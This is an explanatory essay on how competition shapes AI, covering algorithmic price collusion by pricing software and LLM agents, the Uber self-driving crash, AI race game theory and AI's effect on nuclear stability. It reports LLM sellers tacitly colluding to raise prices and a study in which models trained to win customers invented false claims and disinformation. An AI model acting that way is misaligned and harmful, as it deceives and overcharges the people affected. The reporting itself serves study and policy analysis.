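In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four things changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this standard, most of them in the summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, describe the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

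Stations that buy new software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the study used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for encouragement from head office, which should not depend on who manages a particular station.

They found that margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) rose only at stations with a competitor nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, margins should also have risen at stations with no local rivals. The pattern makes more sense if the software weakened competition.

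According to Clark and Ershov, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in two- and three-station areas where every station adopted. Other versions give lower figures for the second effect. The 2020 draft that Assad posted gives 28% for two-station areas, and the MSI (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov gives 30% for areas with two or three stations. In every version, adoption by only some of the local stations made no difference to margins.

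In their January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues report that in areas with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, but only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This looks a lot like what Calvano and colleagues saw in their simulations.

It is unclear, however, how the programs could have learned so quickly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the German stations changed their prices about once an hour, so a program that needs a million rounds to learn would take 114 years. The real software may learn much faster than the simulated kind, which is why that paper tests a more modern method. Another possible explanation is a shared supplier. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations used software from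 a single company, a2i Systems. If two neighbours both took their prices from one supplier, their programs might not have had to discover anything by trial and error. Clark and Ershov could not observe which software each station used, and they know of no direct evidence that any company behaved anticompetitively.

Pricing software can lower prices as well as raise them. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, found that those who adopted automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17% and prices in their markets fell by nearly 10%. But the companies that make the tools then added "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to follow, and the study found these effective. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) shows that when sellers also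 compete through advertising and searching takes shoppers considerable effort, learning programs can settle on prices below the competitive level.

Pricing algorithms can also cause harm without any collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) draws on work showing that competition between these algorithms can keep prices up even if no seller retaliates in order to protect a high price. Suppose that one shop changes its prices once a week and its rival's software responds within minutes. The slower shop has little to gain from a price cut that its rival will quickly undercut, so it may not make one.

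### Language models as sellers

A seller can now tell a general-purpose language model to maximise profit instead of training a program on its own market. Fish and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in Calvano's simulated market, and prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. They tested two versions of the instructions. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, explains that one version told the model to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. Prices were much higher with the first version, although neither told the model to coordinate with anyone. Fish and colleagues also rewound some of the runs, inserted a note about avoiding a price war into the model's plans, and found that it then charged more.

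The effect was weaker when Garra repeated the experiment with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first wording and in 29% with the second.

Those experiments mostly used identical sellers, and real competitors differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, using models from the DeepSeek-R1 family:

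| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with better data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has more reason to take the quick profit from a price cut, and a seller who can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably detect a cut and respond. A difference in model size, by contrast, hardly mattered, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile under realistic conditions.

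Lee's results suggest that conclusion is a little too general. He tested the cheapest models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini 72%, and DeepSeek only 24%. GPT earned none of it because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing the models did not generally reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than its partners' results alone would suggest. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

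Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way a company sets up the model matters too. Models that saw the full history of rivals' prices and named one price each round could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically chose a range of prices and a probability for each, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. How common collusion between language models is in practice may therefore depend on choices that companies might make for other reasons, such as saving money on computing. These are all laboratory results. Keppo and colleagues note that real deployments are too recent to have produced much public data.

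### A law that looks for an agreement

Competition law in most countries forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it does not forbid high prices in themselves or a business's own decision to follow a rival's price. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if the result were the same as a cartel's. A practical reason for the rule is that a court can look for emails and secret meetings, but it can't easily tell whether prices are high because of collusion or because costs went up.

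Lawyers have a stronger case when competitors share a middleman. The best-known example is RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), the US Department of Justice and a group of states allege that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies, and that RealPage used the data to recommend higher rents to their competitors. They also say RealPage pushed landlords to accept the recommendations automatically. If this is true, a court has plenty of human conduct to examine, and the case looks closer to misuse than the German petrol stations do.

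The courts have not settled how far this theory goes. RealPage settled with the federal government and argued that this ended the states' claims, which the states dispute, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Around the start of October 2026, a court refused to dismiss the case. LivCor, one of the landlords, has agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' non-public data to set rents. In a separate case brought by renters, a federal court approved settlements worth almost $360 million, though a legal expert warned that this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Because of those settlements, five attorneys general cannot seek compensation for their residents, though they may still seek fines and court orders, according to Law360's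 *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District of Columbia's own case was due to go before a jury in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Some legislatures have also acted. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, forbids businesses to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the price it recommends. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords. Both laws target software that competitors share, so they would probably not reach two petrol stations whose separate programs had each learned to match the other's price cuts.

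To let authorities act on pricing like that of those stations, *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) calls for a change in policy. As Clark and Ershov describe it, authorities would examine the pricing rule instead of looking for communication. People who collude keep the rule in their heads, but a program's rule is in its code. Authorities could also test the program on simulated markets and flag it if it retaliates against price cuts. Language models make this harder because no line of code contains the rule. Bichler and colleagues add that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions could miss the choices that determine whether prices go up.

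Blame is also hard to assign. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that charged slightly less. A law that punished whoever led the price up would therefore miss the sellers who profited most. Garra instead tested making sellers face expected damages that grow with the overcharge. This brought prices close to the competitive level, while a warning in the instructions reduced them only partly.

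### Would one person's refusal have helped?

The counterfactual test gives different answers for the two markets.

On Freelancer.com, more than 280,000 people bid for jobs during the months Cui and colleagues studied. If any one of them had refused to use AI, employers would still have lost faith in cover letters. The site had more influence, since callbacks became less closely tied to how well letters were tailored in the first month after it launched its AI writing tool. But GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and could write similar letters for anyone willing to pay $20 a month and copy and paste. If Freelancer.com had held its tool back, tailoring would probably have become a weaker signal anyway, only more slowly.

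In a German town with two petrol stations, margins rose only if both adopted the pricing software, so either owner could apparently have prevented the whole increase by refusing. Each was like a government that could prevent a war by staying out of it. But an owner whose neighbour already had the software could expect to earn more by adopting it too, and did not need to know why. Some owners may have guessed that the extra profit came from drivers, but they had no business reason to refuse, and refusing would have helped only the drivers in that town.

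The software companies are easier to replace than the owners. Harrington calls petrol a natural market for an outside developer because prices change often and in complicated ways. If a2i Systems had stayed away, another company might well have taken its place.

The German authorities had more influence over the conditions all stations shared. Since August 2013 they have required every station to report its price changes in real time, partly because they worried about tacit collusion. The rule lets drivers find the cheapest petrol on their phones. It also gives every station's pricing software a complete and immediate record of what its rivals charge, which a seller needs to notice a price cut and respond to it.

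## How does competition lead careful people to build riskier AI?

Markets shape AI because the people who build it have rivals, deadlines and budgets. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the case in February 2019, before the official investigation was finished, and relied on press reports. The investigators' final report, published nine months later, makes the case considerably more complicated.

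### The Uber crash

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for the emergency brake to have prevented the crash. The engineers who had turned it off feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

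Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, attribute a similar story to employees and internal documents. Khosrowshahi was due to try the car around April 2018, which staff called "Dara's ride", and emergency braking was turned off partly to impress him. Uber was losing a lot of money at the time and had planned to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by December, according to Fortune (2018).

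The final report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives other reasons. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also distinguishes two systems that could have braked for Herzberg.

One system was the emergency brake that Volvo fits as standard, which switched itself off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands. The other system was part of Uber's own software. When only hard braking would prevent a collision, the software waited one second to let it check the hazard or the human operator take over. If braking could still prevent the crash after that, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and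 slowed gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. Uber said it had added the wait because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

The software also failed to recognise Herzberg. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. At each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited for one second. The commentators who first blamed the car's vision system were therefore partly right, even though its sensors had detected her in time.

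The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. The NTSB thinks an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

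Visual Expert, a consultant's website, criticises the NTSB for blaming the operator after describing so many other failures. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, may have partly agreed. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", which is almost how Zwetsloot and Dafoe put it.

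The crash is still an awkward example for their argument, which concerns situations in which changing one agent would leave the risk about the same. Here, several single changes would probably have saved Herzberg's life. An attentive operator could have stopped the car, and Volvo's brake most likely could have too. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its brake avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

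The structural question is why so many safeguards were missing at once. For each one, Uber gave the NTSB one explanation and insiders gave the press another. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, summarises the insiders' explanations in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*.

| Decision | Uber's explanation to the NTSB | Insiders' explanation to the press |
|---|---|---|
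| Restrict hard braking by Uber's software | False alarms | A smoother ride for the chief executive |
| Switch off Volvo's brake during testing | Interference between the two systems | None specific to this brake |
| Use one operator per car instead of two | More test cars on the road; a new tablet made the job simpler | More miles of testing before the ride |

The explanations for the first decision are compatible, since a car that brakes unnecessarily is both dangerous to the traffic behind it and embarrassing in a demonstration. Templeton doubts that Uber had a usable emergency brake to turn off. As for the second decision, the interference was a real problem, but Uber solved it after the crash by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should take priority. Apparently nobody had thought this fix worth making before. Uber was testing on public roads again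 nine months after Herzberg's death, with Volvo's brake on.

Uber's decision to remove the second operator looks the most like haste. Uber said the change let it run more cars. Templeton finds that odd for a well-funded project, because safety drivers are much easier to find than test cars, and he suspects that only a rush to get more testing done at once would explain it. But Uber made the change in September and October 2017, about six months before the planned ride. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, explained it differently, saying that testing had been going well and the company had grown complacent.

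Complacency would also explain how Uber supervised the operators who remained. It had cameras pointing at them but seldom looked at the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking the rule against using phones. Even if a different operator had been watching the road that night, someone else might well have been looking at a phone at the wrong moment during another year of testing, because people are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email that had warned top management of frequent accidents.

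The NTSB's findings include neither the chief executive's ride nor Uber's competitors. That does not show they were unimportant, because the agency was looking for ways to make testing safer and did not need to know everyone's motives. But the evidence that they mattered comes mostly from unnamed employees who spoke to reporters, while the evidence for the technical failures and the operator's inattention comes from recordings. Commercial pressure probably made Uber less careful, but it's hard to say how much, or whether the same people would have been careful without it.

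### Training a model to win customers

At Uber, people decided to remove each safeguard. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition could make AI less honest without anyone deciding that it should. The title alludes to "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on competitions that leave everyone worse off. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

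For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to produce the pitch that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The other two tasks worked the same way, with voters or social media users in place of customers. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared new messages with the original material and flagged the harmful ones.

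Training improved the sales pitches modestly. With text feedback, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained version about 56% of the time, while Qwen's won barely more than half. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But some of the trained models' writing contained false claims. One pitch described a watch case as made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. A social media post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

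These are the shares of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
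| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The best-known result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts also became more popular. The two models' average rose from 4.7% to 5.2%.

In their summary, El and Zou also pair some gains with side effects from different training runs, such as a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain came from Llama trained without text feedback, and in that run misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. With 1,024 products in the test, that is one or two extra misleading pitches. El and Zou averaged three runs of the checker, so the checker was probably consistent, but that doesn't show how much the rates would vary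 if they retrained the models.

The direction of the results is still fairly consistent. If customers like a pitch that mentions silicone and cannot check whether the claim is true, training on their choices will favour invented details. This can happen without competition between sellers. In training, each pitch competed only with another by the same model, and a monopolist could do the same by testing two advertisements and keeping the more popular one. A rival makes the practice harder to stop, because a seller who refuses to train Llama this way can expect about 44 customers out of 100, instead of 50, against a seller who does.

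### A race between two laboratories

A laboratory that fears losing a race has a stronger reason to cut corners than a seller who might lose six customers. Suppose that two laboratories are racing to build some powerful system, and each can work carefully or fast. A system built carefully has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and one built fast has a 25% chance. A fast laboratory always beats a careful one, and if both choose the same pace, each wins half the time. Only the winner's system matters. For each laboratory, winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. (All the numbers are invented.)

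The outcome depends on how much each laboratory minds losing to the other. If a rival's safe win is worth 0.4 and both are careful, each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.67. The other values follow in the same way:

| Laboratory A's choice | B careful, B's win worth 0.4 to A | B fast, worth 0.4 | B careful, worth 0.9 | B fast, worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
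| Fast | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

When a rival's win is worth 0.4, each laboratory does better by working fast whatever the other does, so they end up with 0.53 each when they could have had 0.67 by both working slowly. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both laboratories know the risks exactly and neither wants a disaster. If only A slows down, B wins with a fast system and the risk of disaster stays at 25%, whereas if both slow down, it falls to 5%. Here the counterfactual test gives the result that Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect, which it did not for the Uber crash.

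When a rival's win is worth 0.9, a laboratory does better to work carefully if the other does too. Both working carefully is then an equilibrium, and so is both working fast, because a laboratory that expects a rival to win with a risky system would rather build that system itself. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B, and it should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that B will be. That threshold rises quickly as the laboratories value each other's success less. If a rival's win is worth 0.6, A needs to be about 94% sure, and below roughly 0.58 it should work fast even if it is certain that B will be careful.

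A laboratory's choice also depends on how dangerous it believes fast work to be. If the risk were more than about a third, instead of 25%, even the hostile laboratories would stay careful as long as each trusted the other to do the same. The laboratory that thinks the risk is lower is therefore more likely to start the race, and it may sincerely consider itself careful.

### More teams, and what they know about each other

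Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a more general version of the race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When µ is large, capability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

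Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the system has to be safe for the difference to count. So it gains εse/µ. It also makes its own system more dangerous, which costs it ε in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway, or ε/n on average. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

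s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More enmity or more teams mean less safety, and a greater role for skill means more.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, or if everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
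|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. Armstrong and colleagues think real developers may be close to knowing neither, since they know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. That may have been more accurate in 2013 than it is now.

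Later work complicates this result. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that developers who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut more corners. Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models two firms choosing how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities can make a slower pace harder to sustain. This may be because restraint depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. In the same model, a low risk of disaster can keep the firms racing indefinitely, while a high risk rules out racing.

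Some evidence suggests that people behave like the teams in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human players choose between safe and unsafe development under different levels of risk. As the title indicates, players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weaker teams take more risks when teams know only their own capability. But players in an experiment don't have a laboratory's staff, reputation or lawyers to worry about, and losing doesn't lead to a real disaster.

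All these models simplify in ways that matter. A real developer has more than one chance to change its mind, can be wrong about the risks, and has to deal with governments and customers. Some models are more detailed. For example, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide a budget between safety and performance, with a split that depends on the price of computing power. But the added detail doesn't show how much the people who run real laboratories would mind losing, which almost entirely determines the outcome of the simple game.

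### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, based on work by Robert Trager and four colleagues, examines whether better safety technology always helps, whatever the laboratories' motives. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make many, but not all, AI systems safe and share it with every company and government. Developers may use some of the extra safety to go faster, much as a driver with better brakes may leave less distance to the car in front. Economists call this risk compensation.

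In the race between the two laboratories, a safety breakthrough can make disaster more likely. Take the friendlier case, in which a rival's safe win is worth 0.9 and both laboratories are working carefully, so the risk of disaster is 5%. Suppose a breakthrough then cuts the risk of fast work from 25% to 9% but does nothing for careful work, which was already using the best methods. If both laboratories stay careful, each can still expect 0.9025. A laboratory that speeds up while its rival stays careful can now expect 0.91. Fast work has become safe enough to be the better choice, so one laboratory speeds up, its rival follows, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 9%.

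If both laboratories had already been working fast, the same breakthrough would have cut the risk from 25% to 9%. Whether safety research helps in this game therefore depends on how the developers were behaving before and on which kind of work the research makes safer. If the breakthrough had also reduced the risk of careful work from 5% to 3%, the laboratories could have stayed careful.

The example does not show that this often happens. A breakthrough big enough to make fast work as safe as careful work had been would leave nobody worse off. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents the same model, calls safety research plausibly "extremely important" and concludes only that it may not be enough unless people also consider how developers will use it.

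### What companies promise to do about their rivals

AI companies acknowledge the problem in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities, but allows it to adjust them if another developer releases such a system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under a similar clause in Anthropic's policy of October 2024, the company would also press the US government to regulate.

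Anthropic had earlier gone further, committing in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

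In the race between hostile laboratories, that argument is correct. A laboratory that promises to be careful whatever happens will lose to a fast rival, and the risk of disaster will be 25% whether or not it keeps its promise. The argument is much weaker if the laboratories are friendlier. When a rival's safe win is worth 0.9, each laboratory wants to be careful as long as it reasonably expects the other to be careful too, and a public promise is one way to create that expectation. A company that withdraws its promise gives its rivals a reason to doubt it. They may then speed up, which would make the withdrawal seem justified.

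A clause that loosens safeguards only if a rival does so first is harder to judge, because it may look like an excuse prepared in advance but can also work as a deterrent. If each of the hostile laboratories will match the other's pace at once, a laboratory that speeds up can expect only the 0.53 that comes from both working fast, not the 0.75 from winning outright. That is worse than the 0.67 from both being careful, so it has no reason to speed up. Petrol stations can keep prices high without an agreement in the same way, but in the laboratories' case the public benefits.

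For this to work, each laboratory has to see quickly what the other is doing and react to real changes but not to rumours. A laboratory's safety measures are harder to see than prices on a forecourt, and a company under pressure may be too ready to believe that its rivals have weakened theirs. OpenAI's conditions address part of this problem, but under the clause OpenAI itself decides whether they have been met. Proposals from late 2026 for limits shared by all the leading laboratories are meant to make restraint depend less on such judgements.

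Both companies' reasoning is a version of "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". But if the nearest careless rival is a year behind, a company that pauses for six months loses only part of its lead. The models above leave this out because they assume that a careful laboratory loses whenever its rival works fast.

### Are these just ordinary races?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that talk of AI races makes a familiar problem sound more exotic than it is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI arms races may happen but will be specific to particular sectors, and that regulation should be too. Races to the bottom on safety have been common in industry. American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories all went through them, since companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. Once governments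 used inspections, standards and liability to make the companies bear that cost themselves, the races ended. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.)

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as evidence that carelessness doesn't help companies compete. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after an accident, and shut down. Uber sold its self-driving unit. They believe the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes.

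That seems at least partly right. But Waymo also had the backing of Google's parent company and could be patient, whereas Uber's engineers reportedly feared that their unit would not survive the year. Four or five companies are too few to separate the effect of caution from the effect of money. Still, the example is evidence against a simple version of the structural argument. Waymo and Uber were in the same race, under much the same laws, and behaved quite differently, so competition evidently left the people in charge some choice.

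Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to change the game's payoffs. If a laboratory that works fast faces a large enough fine, or loses its permit, being careful becomes the better choice whatever its rival does, and the laboratories don't need to trust each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also recommend this within a country. The two pairs differ mainly over how widely such regulation can work. Inspectors can board a steamboat, but competition between laboratories to build more capable general-purpose models does not belong to any one sector, and companies in one country may point to rivals in another that its regulators have no power over. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about that race because they think most of the danger comes later, when someone puts AI to use in a particular setting, where sectoral rules apply.

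Regulators have also tended to act after people died. This is terrible, but it works if each accident is small enough for everyone else to survive and learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for this to continue. In the race models, the first disaster ends the game and leaves every player with a payoff of 0. The more likely such a disaster is, the less reassuring the history of steamboats is and the more relevant the models are.

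Uber's test cars belonged to the kind of sector that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and the rules were not ready. Federal regulators only asked developers to report voluntarily on their own safety. Arizona's governor issued a new order on self-driving cars on 1 March 2018, 17 days before Herzberg died. It required developers testing with nobody in the car to send the state a written statement that the car met certain conditions. Uber had one person in the car, so it did not have to send one.

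## Can AI make war more likely without being used in it?

A government might take risks with nuclear weapons because of what it thinks a rival's AI can do, even if neither country lets AI control a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that if a crisis escalated for this reason, the fighting might not involve AI at all.

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A country that could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack would have little to fear from that enemy. Each nuclear power therefore tries to ensure that enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, which strategists call a secure second strike. If both sides have this ability, neither gains by attacking first, and both can wait in a crisis. War is still possible, but, as Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), it should happen only if a government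 deliberately chooses it.

Governments protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them, and keeping several kinds so that no single attack can reach them all. Britain relies entirely on submarines, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might help find these weapons. They said the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. It could train software to look for the trucks using pictures of those China parades through Beijing. Software might also help find submarines by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar images of their wakes.

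### Finding twenty launchers

Suppose a state hides 20 mobile launchers and a rival has an independent chance p of finding each one. The rival's chance of finding all 20 is p²⁰.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Launchers missed on average | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The two governments will probably react differently to a rate of 95%. The rival faces a 64% chance that at least one launcher survives to retaliate, which ought to deter almost anyone. The state that owns the launchers faces a 36% chance of losing them all, and may look for ways to avoid that. Better sensors can therefore make the owner fear an attack well before the rival is tempted to launch one.

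The 36% chance of finding all 20 launchers assumes that finding one makes no difference to the chance of finding the next. But the launchers may share a weakness. If they all report their positions over one radio network, and the rival has a 95% chance of breaking into it, then the rival has a 95% chance of finding all 20. Dependence can also help the side hiding the launchers. A rival whose drones can follow only 19 launchers at a time also finds 95% of them, but never all 20. So a planner can't infer much about the chance of finding every launcher from the detection rate alone. If one AI model examines all the images, it may well miss several launchers for the same reason, since a net that hides one from it will probably hide others.

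The rival also has to hit what it finds. Even if it has a 99% chance of detecting each launcher, its chance of destroying all 20 launchers falls from 82% to 29% if each has a 5% chance of driving out of range before the weapon arrives. How far a launcher can get depends on how often the rival looks. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a commercial group of 21 satellites that photographs a given place six times a day on average, and whose owner plans to increase this to as many as 30 times a day. A truck travelling at 40 km/h could get 160 km away in the four hours between visits, but only 32 km away if the interval fell to 48 minutes, which would make the area to search 25 times smaller.

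An attacker needs many warheads to cover even a small area. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports the results of a model built at RAND, an American research organisation. To be confident of destroying one launcher with missiles that take ten minutes to arrive, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. Destroying 20 launchers would therefore take 60 or 100 warheads, and adding 80 convincing decoys would raise that to 300 or 500. An attacker without that many to spare has to tell the real launchers from the decoys. If it recognises each real one 95% of the time, its chance of finding all 20 falls from 36% to 13%. Cruise missiles fired from close by would need only one or two warheads per launcher, but the other side would notice the attacker moving them into position.

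### Why a defensive state might strike first

A state can also respond by building more launchers. If its rival's chance of finding each launcher rises from 95% to 99%, the state needs about 102 launchers instead of 20 to keep the chance of losing them all at 36%. The rival will then see that the state has five times as many launchers.

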